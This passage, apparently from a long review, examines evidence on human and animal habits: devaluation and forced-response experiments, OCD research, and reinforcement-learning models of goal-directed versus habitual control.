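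Vázquez-Millán and colleagues also tested an exploratory finding of Pool and colleagues about stress. Among the 199 people in the multisite study who had completed the questionnaires, longer training seemed to produce habits in those who reported little anxiety and worry, but not in those who reported a lot. Pool and colleagues thought this might explain the original result, because people who volunteer for scanner studies tend to be less anxious. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues found no such effect, but this does not clearly refute the finding, because they combined the questionnaires somewhat differently and their task may not have detected habits at all.

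#### Exploratory analyses

Vázquez-Millán and colleagues linked weak devaluation to habit-like pressing in analyses they did not preregister. They subtracted each student's pleasantness rating of the devalued outcome from the student's rating of the valued one. A large difference suggests that the student understood the message and disliked the outcome that now cost money, while a difference near zero suggests that the message did not work.

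Students with a larger difference in ratings adjusted their pressing more. The rank correlation was 0.32, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the two orderings match exactly. The less sensitive cluster also rated the devalued outcome as more pleasant than the other cluster did, while the two clusters rated the valued outcome about the same. The students gave their ratings before the test, so their pressing in the test could not have influenced the ratings.

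The researchers then reanalysed the two snack studies, using the change in how much each person liked the two foods. People whose liking for the eaten food fell more, relative to the other food, again adjusted their pressing more. The correlation was 0.20 in Pool's data and 0.28 in Gera's. The fall in general hunger did not predict pressing in either data set.

In Gera's data, people in the insensitive cluster still found the eaten food more pleasant than those in the sensitive cluster did. In Pool's data, the insensitive cluster instead seemed to have lost more of its liking for the food that was supposed to keep its value, although this difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. If a meal of corn chips also puts someone off chocolate, they may press less for both. The two changes would then cancel out, giving a score close to zero, the same as for someone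 whose pressing has not changed at all.

All three correlations are modest, so they are evidence that failed devaluation accounts for some habit-like pressing, but not that it accounts for most of it. Even students in the less sensitive cluster rated the devalued outcome well below the valued one on average, so many of them had understood the message at least partly. Ratings are an imprecise measure of what someone wants, which could make the relationship look weaker than it is. A more direct test would include only people who clearly disliked the devalued outcome and count how many still pressed for it at the old rate.

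The experiment also had no comparison group that earned snacks and ate its fill of one. It used money instead of food, and a message on a screen instead of a full stomach, so either change, or both, could explain the better results. An explicit message might encourage people to think about what they are doing. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues reply that people given explicit instructions in other tasks still showed stronger habits after longer training when they were under time pressure.

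Still, the evidence supports failed devaluation better than fast habits. The main evidence for fast habits is that many people did not adjust their pressing, but each of the three data sets gives some reason to think that devaluation had not fully worked on those people. The contingency experiments with people had a similar problem, because those who kept pressing often believed that pressing still produced rewards.

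The students may still have formed habits. They could press at their own pace, which gave them time to notice an urge to press and resist it. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues accept that they cannot tell whether habits formed during training, and they doubt that this kind of task can measure habits in people.

### Checking each participant

Before calling a particular person's behaviour habitual, a researcher needs to know whether devaluation worked on that person. The simplest check is to ask the person to rate both outcomes before and after devaluation. De Wit and colleagues asked people how pleasant they usually found a snack and, separately, how much they wanted to eat it right now, but only the second question is about the snack's current value. The reanalysis of the snack studies suggests that asking about general hunger is a poor substitute for asking about each food.

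Vázquez-Millán and colleagues collected ratings only after devaluation, which they list as a limitation. A student who rated gold −1 might have disliked it a little from the start or changed their mind completely. Asking for the post-devaluation rating just before the test may remind people what the outcome is worth and make them more goal-directed, while asking after it invites them to justify what they did.

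Researchers should also test whether people understand the task. The 16 students whom Vázquez-Millán and colleagues excluded made up 13% of their sample. Someone who doesn't know which image goes with gold can look habitual, as can a rat that hasn't learned which lever earns which food. In de Wit's coin experiment, 6 of the 43 people apparently misunderstood the instructions, because they responded more for the coins that lost them points or did not respond at all for the valuable ones. It helps to ask people which action earns which outcome, what earning that outcome will now do, and whether they have any other reason to want it.

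A score that subtracts the press rate for the devalued outcome from the rate for the valued one can make people who press slowly look insensitive to devaluation. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues found students in the "insensitive" cluster who had never pressed for the devalued outcome during the test. These students had pressed very little in training. Someone who goes from 0.2 presses a second to none for the devalued outcome, and keeps pressing at 0.2 for the valued one, scores only 0.2 despite having adjusted completely. Checking the actual press rates reveals the mistake, and so does normalising the score.

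It also helps to decide before the test what counts as successful devaluation. Suppose a woman eats a bowl of corn chips and then keeps pressing a button to earn more. If she rated her liking for the chips 4 both before and after the meal, her pressing can't show whether she is acting from habit, even if the group's average rating fell sharply. If her rating fell to −4, and she knows which button earns the chips and doesn't plan to save them for later, habit becomes a much more likely explanation.

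## Finding direct evidence of habit

In devaluation and contingency tests, researchers infer a habit from a failure to adjust, but distraction, ignorance of the outcome or another goal can produce the same failure. Watson and colleagues warn against assuming that any action that isn't goal-directed must be a habit.

Better evidence would be an effect we would expect from a habit but not from these other explanations, such as a particular kind of mistake. If long practice has linked a symbol to one key, people in a hurry should still press that key after it has become the wrong one, and do so more often than people who have hardly practised. Someone who is merely confused should press all the wrong keys about equally often.

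### The forced-response experiment

Hardwick, Forrence and colleagues (2019), in *Time-dependent competition between goal-directed and habitual response preparation*, looked for cases where people mistakenly give a practised response that no longer suits their goal. They proposed that a familiar stimulus makes people prepare the practised response without necessarily starting it. Given enough time, people replace it with one that suits their current goal, so an observer sees no sign of the habit. This could explain why de Wit and colleagues found so little effect of long training.

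Twenty-two people learned which of four keys to press for each of four unfamiliar symbols. They practised 1,000 trials a day for four days and became 81 milliseconds (ms) faster on average. On the fifth day, the researchers swapped the correct keys for two symbols and left the other two unchanged. People then learned the new arrangement at their own pace until they had responded correctly to every symbol five times in a row.

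This took them 44 trials on average. The same people also completed a minimal-practice condition, in which they learned other symbols only to this standard before the swap. They needed 40 trials in that condition, which was not reliably different. So four days of practice seemed to have created no habit.

The researchers then controlled how long people had to prepare. On each trial, people heard four evenly spaced tones and had to press a key in time with the fourth. The symbol appeared at a random moment up to 1,200 ms before that tone. People had only the remaining time to prepare, so they could not avoid a mistake by slowing down. The table shows how people responded to the swapped symbols after four days of practice.

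| Preparation time | Responses to the swapped symbols |
|---|---|
| Less than about 300 ms | Guesses, with each key at about the chance rate of 25% |
| About 300–600 ms | The old key more often than chance |
| More than about 600 ms | Fewer and fewer old responses, and more correct ones |
| 900–1,200 ms | Mostly correct, but still more old responses than after minimal practice |

To compare the conditions, the researchers found the shortest preparation time at which people could respond accurately to the unchanged symbols. When people had up to 300 ms more than this, old responses were 25 percentage points more common after four days of practice than after minimal practice. When they had 300 to 600 ms more, the difference was 7 points. When they had too little time to respond accurately, there was no reliable difference.

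The old responses depended on practice with those particular symbols, not on getting used to the task. Half the people had already practised other symbols for four days before the minimal-practice condition, and they showed no sign of habit there.

#### A race between two responses

Hardwick and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple model. The old response is ready at time T₁ after the symbol appears, and the new one at a later time T₂. Both times vary from trial to trial. A person who has to respond at time t gives the old response if it is ready and the new one has not yet replaced it. Leaving out guesses and lapses:

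P(old response at t) = P(T₁ < t) × P(T₂ > t)

Suppose that after 450 ms the old response is ready on 90% of trials and the new one on 30%. The person will give the old response on 0.9 × 0.7 = 63% of trials. If after 900 ms the old response is always ready and the new one is ready on 95% of trials, the person will give the old response on only 5%. This model described 17 of the 22 people better than a model with no habit did. After minimal practice, the model with no habit was better for 21 of the 22.

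In a second experiment, 14 other people practised for 20 days, or 20,000 trials. When preparation time was slightly longer than the minimum needed for an accurate response, they gave the old response 10 percentage points more often than people with four days of practice. At longer preparation times, the two groups did not differ reliably.

People had also become faster at preparing the old response, which left a longer interval before the new one replaced it. When the researchers changed only this speed in the model of the four-day data, the model closely predicted the extra mistakes. A person may therefore make more habitual mistakes because they are more skilled, even if the habit is no stronger. The same group made more of these mistakes when they could take their time, probably because they kept to the fast pace they had practised.

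These experiments provide much better evidence of habit in people than the snack and money experiments, because the mistake is specific and depends on practice. However, they changed which key was correct, not the value of any outcome. They therefore show that practice makes people prepare a particular movement, but not that this preparation is unaffected by the value of what the movement earns. Hardwick and colleagues also say it is unclear how their results relate to lever pressing, where a rat decides whether to respond at all.

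### Adding time pressure to devaluation

*Does time pressure reveal habits?* (Rafei, Suddell and colleagues, 2026) lists several studies that replicated the finding that old responses are common when preparation time is short. It then tests whether time pressure also reveals habits after devaluation.

Over six sessions and 1,440 trials, people in both experiments learned which of two responses to make to each of four coloured buildings. A correct response earned points and a picture of a face or a landscape. In the remapping experiment, 28 people then learned that the correct responses for two buildings had changed. In the devaluation experiment, 29 people learned that one kind of picture was no longer wanted, and that they should not respond to the buildings that led to it. Everyone then had between 0.2 and 1.4 seconds to prepare each response.

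Remapping produced the expected pattern. With less than half a second to prepare, people were correct on about 89% of trials with unchanged buildings but only 64% with changed ones. The rate of old responses fell by 19 percentage points with 0.5–0.8 seconds to prepare, and by 28 points with 1.1–1.4 seconds.

Devaluation did not. People correctly held back on about 83% of devalued trials even at the shortest preparation times, and having longer made no reliable difference. But they also held back on about 21% of the trials where they should have responded, so time pressure seems to have made them less likely to respond at all. Rafei and colleagues allowed for this with an index:

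Habit index = 1 − [P(response | valued) − P(response | devalued)]

Responding on 80% of valued trials and 20% of devalued ones gives an index of 0.4, and responding equally often on both gives an index of 1. With more time, the average index fell by at most about 0.06, while a similar index for remapping fell by up to 0.41.

The contrast may arise because people had to choose a different response after remapping but only had to withhold one after devaluation. Rafei and colleagues describe an experiment by Du and Haith that tested people under time pressure after one day of training. Habits were much stronger when people had to switch responses than when they had to withhold them. Extra practice made withholding harder only for associations that people had learned outside the laboratory, such as A with 1 and B with 2. The usual human devaluation test may therefore miss habits that a few days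 of training can produce.

Neither experiment by Rafei and colleagues included a group with little practice, so some of the early mistakes may not have come from habit. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* compared moderate training with overtraining in a task where people switched between two sets of responses. When people responded after about half a second to a second, the overtrained group was more biased towards the responses they had practised most than the moderately trained group was. By 2.5–3 seconds the difference had largely gone. This counts against the idea that overtrained people were simply tired or had weak goal-directed control, since either should have affected their later responses too.

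### Measuring the time it takes to switch

David Luque and his colleagues look for habits in how long people take to respond correctly. Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024) used a version of their task in *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*. People gave cookies to one of two aliens in exchange for diamonds worth 5, 10 or 100 points. They trained for four days. On the first and last days, the experimenters devalued some of the diamonds, which could change which alien was the better choice for a cookie.

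If someone usually responds in 500 ms but takes 650 ms to choose the other alien, the switch cost is 150 ms. The measure can detect a habit that slows people down even if they overcome it every time. In *The neural basis of habit formation measured in goal-directed response switching*, people lost more speed and accuracy, relative to their training, when they switched away from overtrained responses than when they switched away from less practised ones.

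Part of that difference in speed could come from how the comparison works. People had become faster at the overtrained responses, so they would show a larger slowdown even if they took equally long to switch in both cases. The loss of accuracy is open to the same objection, because they had also been more accurate at the overtrained responses.

Switch costs and forced-response mistakes may not measure the same thing. Martínez-López and colleagues gave both tasks to the same people and, according to Rafei and colleagues, found no correlation between the scores. Either test may still detect an effect of practice in a group, but a high score on one is little reason to call someone habit-prone in general.

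### Obsessive-compulsive disorder

People with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) have intrusive, distressing thoughts and repeat acts to neutralise them. For example, someone with unwanted thoughts of harming a relative may keep checking that the relative is safe. The checking resembles a habit because it is repetitive and hard to stop. But the person also has a goal, to relieve the distress or prevent the harm.

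The best-known evidence for the habit explanation is a 2011 experiment by Claire Gillan and colleagues. *An Investigation of the Prerequisites to Goal-Directed Control* (Ironside, 2023) describes it in detail. People saw a fruit on a box and learned whether to press the left or right key to get the fruit inside. They then learned that two of the six fruits they could win had lost their value. As boxes appeared in quick succession, they had to press the correct key if the fruit inside was still valuable and hold back if it was not.

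Patients with OCD responded for devalued fruits more often than the comparison group did. A strong habit would explain this, but so would poorer knowledge of the task. The patients knew less about which fruit was in which box, and were worse at saying which key had earned each fruit. Someone who doesn't know that a box contains a devalued fruit has no reason to withhold the response.

The usual score, the response rate for valued fruits minus the rate for devalued ones, also doesn't separate different kinds of failure. A person who responds on 90% of both kinds of trial scores zero, and so does a person who responds on 30% of both. The first pattern could be a habit, but the second person often fails to respond even for valued fruits, which looks more like poor learning or inattention.

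Ironside gave a modified version of the task to 114 adults with OCD symptoms, recruited from universities and the community. OCD was more strongly linked to difficulty in carrying out goal-directed actions than to habitual insensitivity to devaluation. Participants' apparent habits depended strongly on how well they had learned the relations between boxes, keys and fruits. This is good evidence against treating the usual score as a direct measure of habit, although it doesn't rule out stronger habits in some patients.

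#### Avoiding something unpleasant

Poor knowledge is a less obvious explanation for continued responding when the experimenter disconnects a shock in front of the person. In *Mapping affective pathways to compulsion*, Sallie, Casero and colleagues (2025) cite experiments by Gillan and colleagues in which people with OCD were more likely than others to keep making a well-practised avoidance response after the shock was disconnected. However, an anxious person might keep responding just in case, which would be goal-directed.

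Sallie and colleagues studied similar persistence in 443 adults who reported no psychiatric disorder. People pressed keys to prevent a scream or a scraping sound. The experimenters then reduced the volume of one sound to 15% and counted how often people still responded to its signal. People who persisted more tended to have more symptoms of anxiety and depression, and these symptoms statistically accounted for the link between persistence and obsessive-compulsive symptoms.

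The experiment cannot show whether anxiety produces habits or gives people a reason to keep pressing the key. A quiet scream may still be unpleasant, and pressing the key takes little effort. The experiment also didn't compare long and short training. The evidence therefore doesn't justify calling the persistence "habitual avoidance".

#### A month of practice at home

If people with OCD form habits unusually easily, they should show it after long practice. *Action-sequence learning, habits and automaticity in obsessive-compulsive disorder* describes a study in which patients and healthy people practised sequences of finger movements on a smartphone every day for a month. The researchers expected the movements to become automatic faster in patients, but they report that both groups learned the sequences and reached automaticity equally well. One reviewer of the paper read the results as showing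 that patients took longer.

Patients with stronger compulsive and habitual tendencies chose to practise more and reported some relief from their symptoms. After the month of training, the researchers offered patients and healthy people a choice between a familiar sequence and simpler movements. When the simpler movements offered more money, both groups generally adjusted their choices. When the options differed in physical effort, patients were more likely than healthy people to prefer the longer, familiar sequence.

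Another reviewer objected that the sequences might be skills that people performed for a purpose. The researchers replied that the movements met other criteria Balleine and Dezfouli had listed for habit, such as fast and consistent performance. They agreed to call the sequences "procedural habits" and accepted that patients might have chosen the familiar sequence because they valued performing it.

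The reviewer has the better case under the definition based on outcome value, because practice also makes goal-directed actions fast and consistent. The month of practice shows that patients can become as automatic as anyone else, but it is little evidence that their movements were independent of what they wanted.

Researchers could use the forced-response model to compare the two explanations of OCD. If patients prepare practised responses unusually quickly, T₁ should be earlier and they should make extra mistakes mainly at short preparation times. If their goal-directed control is slow, T₂ should be later and their mistakes should continue at longer preparation times. In that case, they should also be slow to respond correctly to symbols they have barely practised, where there is no old habit to overcome.

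### Goal-directed explanations of apparent habits

Agnes Moors, Jan De Houwer, Eike Buabang and their colleagues argue that many apparent habits are goal-directed actions. People may be pursuing a goal that the experimenter has not considered, or acting on a wrong or outdated belief.

In a devaluation task, people may try to earn points and pay little attention to which picture comes with them. De Houwer and colleagues found that people often know little about the outcomes in such tasks unless the task specifically tests that knowledge. In an experiment by Rafei, Buabang and colleagues, people's knowledge of which building led to which picture fell from 93% correct in the first session to 79% just before the devaluation test. The researchers corrected people's mistakes before the test, but those who had known less were still less sensitive to devaluation. The correlation between knowledge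 and the habit index was −0.39 after the researchers excluded two people who seemed to ignore the instructions.

Forgetting might be part of forming a habit, since people who respond automatically have less need to remember the outcome. But someone who has forgotten the outcome will fail the test with or without a stimulus–response association, so the test cannot distinguish forgetting from habit.

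Buabang and colleagues also suggest that people make mistakes under time pressure because they rely on outdated beliefs. Suppose a man's office has moved from the third floor to the fifth, and in a hurry he presses 3 in the lift. The sight of the buttons may have triggered a practised movement, or he may have wanted to get to his office and briefly acted on the old belief that it was on the third floor. If old beliefs come to mind faster than new ones, both explanations predict fewer mistakes when people have more time to respond. The forced-response experiments alone therefore don't show that stimulus–response associations cause the mistakes.

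#### Responses triggered by a cue

A response triggered by a cue may still depend on the current value of an outcome. *Motivational control of habits* (Eder, Mitschke and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered brain-imaging study that tested this in 41 people playing stockbrokers. They learned which shapes signalled which of three invented currencies and, separately, which buttons earned each currency. When a shape later appeared, they more often pressed the button that earned the currency it signalled, although they had never practised that response to the shape.

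After the experimenters announced that one currency was worthless, its shape no longer increased pressing for it. By contrast, in rats that had learned two responses in alternation, food still prompted a response after devaluation. In an earlier study with popcorn and chocolate sweets, filling people up on one food also did not reduce the effect of its cue. Eder and colleagues suggest that food keeps some value after a satisfying meal, while a worthless currency has none.

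The change could mean that the cue prompts a response only when its outcome is valuable, or that the cue still prompts the response but the person suppresses it. Eder and colleagues had predicted suppression, and therefore more activity in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, a brain region they associate with deciding how much control to exert. Activity there decreased, and they concluded that people had used the current value of the currency without exerting extra control.

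The behavioural result is good evidence that a response can be cue-triggered and still sensitive to value. The brain result is less decisive, since lower activity in one region does not rule out every kind of suppression. The study also deliberately avoided training people to press in response to the shapes, so it does not test whether a response made thousands of times to the same cue would also be sensitive to value.

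#### The dual-process reply

Some critics object to the definition of habit as well as the evidence. Kruglanski and Szumowska argue that defining habits as independent of goals begs the question, because any behaviour found to depend on a goal could not count as a habit. But the definition only states what would count as a habit, and experiments are still needed to show whether any behaviour fits it.

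Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) reply that such experiments already exist. They cite research on animal learning, the human brain and everyday behaviour as evidence that places, times of day and preceding actions can trigger habits without activating a goal. They distinguish these habits from automatic behaviour that still depends on having a goal, such as pressing 3 in the lift because a person wants to get to work.

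The rat experiments give the dual-process view its best support. Overtrained rats normally ignored devaluation, but an unexpected meal just before the test made them sensitive to it, so they still knew what the lever produced. An outdated belief does not explain well why rats without the meal kept pressing, because the experimenters had not changed what the lever produced and the rats had learned that the food was now bad. Watson and colleagues also cite mice that pressed the same lever for the same food in a goal-directed way in one setting and out of habit in another. These mice were unlikely to have a general inability to learn about the outcome, though they had trained on different schedules in the two settings and might have learned different things about pressing.

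A useful experiment in people would combine remapping and devaluation. Participants could practise pressing a left key that earns gold after one symbol and silver after another. The experimenter would then make the right key correct for both symbols, make gold worthless, and test participants under time pressure. If they mistakenly press left because they think it still earns something they want, they should do so less often for the gold symbol than for the silver one. If the symbols trigger the practised movement directly, they should make the mistake about equally often for both.

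People would also have to show, under the same time pressure, that they knew gold was worthless and which symbol had gone with it. Otherwise, a defender of the goal-directed account could say that they had relied on the old value of gold as well as the old key. The account would then predict the same mistakes as a stimulus–response association, and this experiment could not tell the two apart.

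## Planning and stored values as a computational criterion

Reinforcement learning is the branch of computer science that studies how a system can learn from rewards which actions to take. Researchers use its algorithms to build artificial systems and to model animals and people. The algorithms differ in what they store during training and what they calculate when choosing an action. This difference suggests a criterion for goal-directed control that does not rely on words such as "belief" and "desire".

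### States, actions and values

In reinforcement learning, a state is a situation the learner can be in, such as standing at a lever. An action is something the learner can do in a state, and it leads to other states with certain probabilities. A reward is a number for how good an event is, such as 1 for a pellet and 0 for an empty food tray.

The value of an action, written Q, is the total reward the learner can expect after taking it. A rat that presses a lever still has to walk to the tray before it can eat, so pressing is valuable only because of what comes next. Many algorithms give delayed rewards less weight by multiplying them by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for each step of delay.

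A learner that knows the value of each of its actions can favour the most valuable one. Model-free and model-based control are two ways of getting those values.

A model-free controller stores a value for each action and adjusts it after every experience. The adjustment depends on a prediction error, δ:

δ = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here r is the reward that followed action a in state s, and s′ is the state that came next. The term max Q(s′, a′) is the stored value of the best action in that next state, and it stands in for the rewards still to come. The controller then moves the stored value part of the way towards what happened:

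new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) + αδ

The learning rate α sets the step size. Suppose α is 0.1, the stored value of pressing starts at 0, and food follows a press directly. The first pellet gives a prediction error of 1 and raises the value to 0.1. The second gives a prediction error of 0.9 and raises the value to 0.19. If pressing yields food with probability 0.9, the stored value eventually settles near 0.9.

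A model-based controller stores what leads to what and how good each result is. It works out the value of an action only when it needs it:

Q(a) = Σ P(o | a) × V(o)

In this sum over the possible outcomes o, P(o | a) is the probability of outcome o after action a, and V(o) is what that outcome is worth now. For the lever, the sum is (0.9 × 1) + (0.1 × 0) = 0.9. When the reward is several steps away, the controller has to search a tree of possible futures, which takes time and memory.

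### Devaluation under each kind of control

By the end of training, both controllers assign pressing a value of 0.9. Suppose an experimenter then makes the food repulsive while the lever is absent, so that the food's value falls to −1. The planner now computes the value of pressing as (0.9 × −1) + (0.1 × 0) = −0.9, which is lower than the value of doing nothing, 0, so it stops pressing. The model-free controller has not pressed since the food changed, so no prediction error has altered its stored value of 0.9, and it keeps pressing.

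The same arithmetic shows why experimenters withhold the food during the test. If a press delivered the repulsive food, the prediction error would be −1 − 0.9 = −1.9, and the stored value would fall to 0.71 after one press. The model-free controller would soon stop pressing too. When a press delivers nothing, the stored value falls only to 0.81, and it would fall by the same amount if the food were still delicious.

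Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, built an influential theory on this contrast. They proposed that goal-directed actions come from model-based control, which they associated with the prefrontal cortex, and that habits come from model-free control in the dorsolateral striatum. The theory was appealing partly because model-free learning already explained much about dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain. The activity of dopamine neurons resembles the prediction error δ.

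### The successor representation

An animal can pass the devaluation test without planning at the moment of choice. An algorithm called the successor representation stores predictions about which states will follow, and multiplies them by what those states are currently worth. According to *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, the idea goes back to Peter Dayan. In its simplest form:

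V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) × R(s′)

M(s, s′) is the number of future visits to state s′ that the learner expects when starting from s, with later visits discounted. R(s′) is the current reward in s′. In the lever example, the learner has stored that pressing leads to the food state 0.9 times on average. When the food's reward falls to −1, the learner multiplies 0.9 by −1 and gets −0.9. This is the same answer the planner gets, but the learner doesn't have to search a tree of future states.

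The shortcut fails when the links between states change. Suppose a maze's left corridor leads through room A to food, and its right corridor leads through room B to an empty box. After a rat has learned the maze, the experimenter swaps the exits of the two rooms and places the rat directly in each room, so that it sees where the exits now lead without entering the corridors.

Back at the start, a rat that plans combines what it already knew about the corridors with what it has just learned about the rooms, and goes right. A rat using the successor representation goes left, because its stored prediction for the left corridor still includes food. It would have to travel through the corridor again to correct that prediction. If the experimenter had kept the exits the same and moved the food to the other box, both rats would have gone right. A rat using a model-free controller would have gone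 left in both cases.

#### Testing people with changed rewards and changed links

Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017), in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*, used this difference to test people. In their first experiment, 58 people played 20 short games. In each game they saw sequences of three images that ended in different rewards, and rated which starting image led to more reward. They then saw the sequences only from the middle image onwards. In some games the experimenters had swapped the rewards of the final images, and in others they had swapped the links between the middle and final images. Either change reversed which starting image was better. People then rated the starting images again, without having seen a full sequence since the change.

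People adjusted their ratings more after a change in rewards than after a change in links (p < 0.01). But they adjusted far more after a change in links than in control games where nothing changed. They also answered more slowly after a change in links than after a change in rewards.

None of the three algorithms alone fits these results. A model-free controller would adjust to neither change, a perfect planner would adjust equally to both, and a pure successor representation would not adjust to new links. Momennejad and colleagues therefore favour a mixture of planning and the successor representation. On this account, the slower answers may reflect extra planning when the stored predictions had become wrong.

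People might also have found new links harder to learn than new rewards, but this is less likely because they took about as long to learn either change. In a second experiment, people chose their own route through the rooms of a castle, and the researchers added a condition in which only the rewards changed, but a different choice became best in a middle room. A successor representation has trouble with this too, because its predictions from the starting room are based on the person's old choice in the middle room. *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* cites the experiment as evidence that people have difficulty with such changes.

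A drop in pressing after devaluation is therefore good evidence that the animal used the food's current value, but weak evidence that it planned. To test for planning, an experimenter also has to change one of the links between the action and the outcome, and let the animal learn about the change without performing the action.

### Which controller acts

If the brain contains both a planner and a store of values, something has to determine which one controls an action when they disagree. Researchers call this arbitration. An account of arbitration should explain why overtraining often produces habits, and why rats trained to perform two actions for two different foods usually stay goal-directed.

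#### Choosing the less uncertain estimate

In Daw, Niv and Dayan's theory, each controller estimates the value of an action and how uncertain that estimate is. The estimate with the smaller variance guides the choice. For example, if early in training the planner values pressing at 0.85 with a variance of 0.01, and the model-free controller values it at 0.6 with a variance of 0.03, the rat uses the planner's 0.85.

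The planner is more certain early on because it makes better use of limited experience. When a rat first finds food in the tray after pressing, a planner can connect the food with the press at once. A model-free controller first raises the value of going to the tray, and that value can raise the value of pressing only on a later trial.

With long training, the stored value becomes accurate, but the planner's estimates remain somewhat noisy because each step of the search adds error. In the simulations, the model-free controller therefore took over lever pressing but not going to the tray, which is one step closer to the food and so needs a shorter search. Rats also seem to keep adjusting their visits to the tray after overtraining, but Daw and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for this is weaker. In the experiment they used, the effect was significant only when they pooled several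 groups of rats, some with brain damage.

The theory attributes the effect of a second action to experience. When a rat divides its time between two levers and two foods, its recent experience of each is more limited. This impairs the model-free controller more than the planner, so the planner continues to control behavior.

Daw, Niv and Dayan also reinterpret incentive learning. They suggest that tasting a food in a new state, such as thirst, mainly makes the planner's estimates more certain, which lets it take control from the model-free controller. If a rat starts pressing less only after tasting a devalued food again, Dickinson and Balleine would say that it had been goal-directed all along but was using an old value. Daw and his colleagues would say that its pressing had been habitual. Their theory makes the testable prediction that rats with damage to the habit system should press less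 without needing to taste the food again.

#### Weighing accuracy against time

Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, object that the planner in Daw's model searches at every choice, even when the stored value controls the action. Practice would then save no time, yet people and animals often decide faster as they learn. Rats at a fork in a maze often pause and turn their heads from one path to the other, and they do this less after long training.

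In Keramati's model, the planner runs only when its answer is likely to be worth the wait. The benefit of planning is the value of perfect information, which depends on how likely the planner's answer is to change the choice. The cost is the reward the animal could have earned in the meantime:

Plan if: value of perfect information > average reward rate × planning time

Suppose a rat's stored values are 0.6 for pressing and 0.5 for its best alternative, but the rat thinks there is a 20% chance that pressing is really worth only 0.2. If it discovered this, it would switch to the alternative and gain 0.3. Otherwise pressing is still better, so the rat gains nothing from finding out. The value of perfect information about pressing is therefore 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. If the rat normally gets 0.1 units of reward a second and planning takes 0.3 seconds, it gives up 0.03 units by planning. This is less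 than 0.06, so the rat plans.

With practice, the chance that pressing is that bad might fall to 5%. The benefit of planning would then be 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.015, which is less than the cost, so the rat would rely on the stored value. In the simulations, behaviour was therefore sensitive to devaluation after 40 training trials but not after 240.

During the extinction test, the food stopped coming and the average reward rate fell, so the simulated rats lost little reward by taking time to plan. After a delay, the overtrained rats began planning again and stopped favouring the lever. A real rat that did this would look habitual at the start of the test and goal-directed later.

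This model predicts goal-directed control whenever two available actions have similar values, because the animal can never be sure which is better. Daw's model sometimes predicts otherwise. The table shows what Keramati and colleagues expect from the two models after long training with both levers available at once.

| What the levers earn | Daw's model | Keramati's model |
|---|---|---|
| Different foods of equal value | Goal-directed | Goal-directed |
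| The same food | Goal-directed or habitual, depending on the settings | Goal-directed |
| Different foods of clearly different value | Goal-directed | Habitual |

When Keramati and his colleagues published, experiments had confirmed only the prediction for different foods of equal value. They noted that Dickinson's theory based on the correlation between pressing and food predicts habit in the other two cases, so both would be worth testing.

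Neither model explains all the findings. Keramati's model assumes that planning always gives the true values, which cannot be right at the start of training. It also compares only actions that are available together, so it does not explain why rats stayed goal-directed when they practised two actions in separate sessions. Daw's model explains that result better, but it does not explain why people decide faster with practice. Both sets of simulations used separate trials, so they don't address the difference between ratio and interval schedules.

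### Habits without stored values

Both models identify habits with model-free control. The evidence for this is weaker than it may seem, because any controller that ignores the outcome at the moment of choice will fail a devaluation test. For example, the situation might trigger whatever the animal has usually done there, without any stored estimate of reward.

Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019), in *Habits without Values*, developed a model of this kind. Performing an action strengthens the habit directly, whether or not a reward follows. Rewards still matter indirectly, because a goal-directed process makes the animal repeat actions that pay. A simple rule with this property updates a habit strength H for an action each time the animal is in the relevant situation:

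- If the animal performs the action: new H = H + α(1 − H)
- If the animal does something else: new H = H − αH

With α at 0.1, a habit strength that starts at 0 reaches about 0.88 after 20 repetitions. If the food then stops and the rat presses ten more times, the habit strength rises to about 0.96, because the rat has repeated the action. Under the model-free rule with the same learning rate, ten unrewarded presses would reduce a stored value of 0.9 to about 0.31.

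A value-free habit cannot control behaviour alone, because it would never start favouring a rewarded action or stop once the reward had gone. A goal-directed process has to change what the animal does, and the old habit then fades as the animal does other things.

Miller and his colleagues showed in simulations that their model reproduces insensitivity to devaluation and contingency degradation, as well as the effects of reward schedules on habit formation. It also explains why people and animals tend to repeat recent choices regardless of reward. Stored values are therefore unnecessary for explaining these findings, but animals may still have them, since a model-free controller, which uses stored values, also fails the devaluation test.

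The two accounts make different predictions when animals repeat two responses equally often but receive more reward for one of them. If habits are stored values, the better-rewarded response should become the stronger habit, whereas the two habits should be equally strong if only repetition matters. Hu and colleagues found that rats pressed more persistently for a devalued food on a lever that had frequently delivered food, which seems to favour the stored-value account. But unless the rats had pressed both levers equally often in training, repetition could also explain the result.

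### Habits as action sequences

A third account treats a habit as a sequence of actions that has joined into a unit. Dezfouli and Balleine (2013), in *Actions, Action Sequences and Habits*, give the example of someone who decides to eat at a restaurant across the road. The decision is goal-directed, but it sets off a practised sequence of walking to the crossing, looking left and stepping out. The person does not evaluate each movement. A visitor from France might therefore look left in London, where the nearest traffic comes from the right, even though the decision to cross is sensible.

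In this account, the goal-directed process chooses between single actions and whole sequences, so there is no need for a separate arbiter. Once a sequence has started, the person performs each action without checking the result of the previous one.

To test this, Dezfouli and Balleine had 15 people complete 270 trials of a version of the two-step task, which researchers also use to infer planning. On each trial, the first key press brought up one of two slot machines, partly at random, and people then pressed one of two keys on that machine to try to win money. The important trials were those on which people got a different machine from the one on the previous trial.

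Suppose a man presses left, gets one of two machines, then presses right and wins. On the next trial he presses left again but gets the other machine. If he has stored a separate value for each key on each machine, his win with the right key on the first machine gives him no reason to press right on the second. If he has learned left–right as a single sequence, he should tend to press right anyway.

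People tended to repeat the second press when they had just won and had repeated the first press. Winning alone did not have this effect, so they were not simply transferring the value of a key from one machine to the other. Their second press was also faster when they repeated the whole rewarded sequence than when they repeated only its first press. This difference did not appear after unrewarded trials, which counts against the idea that switching keys is always slower.

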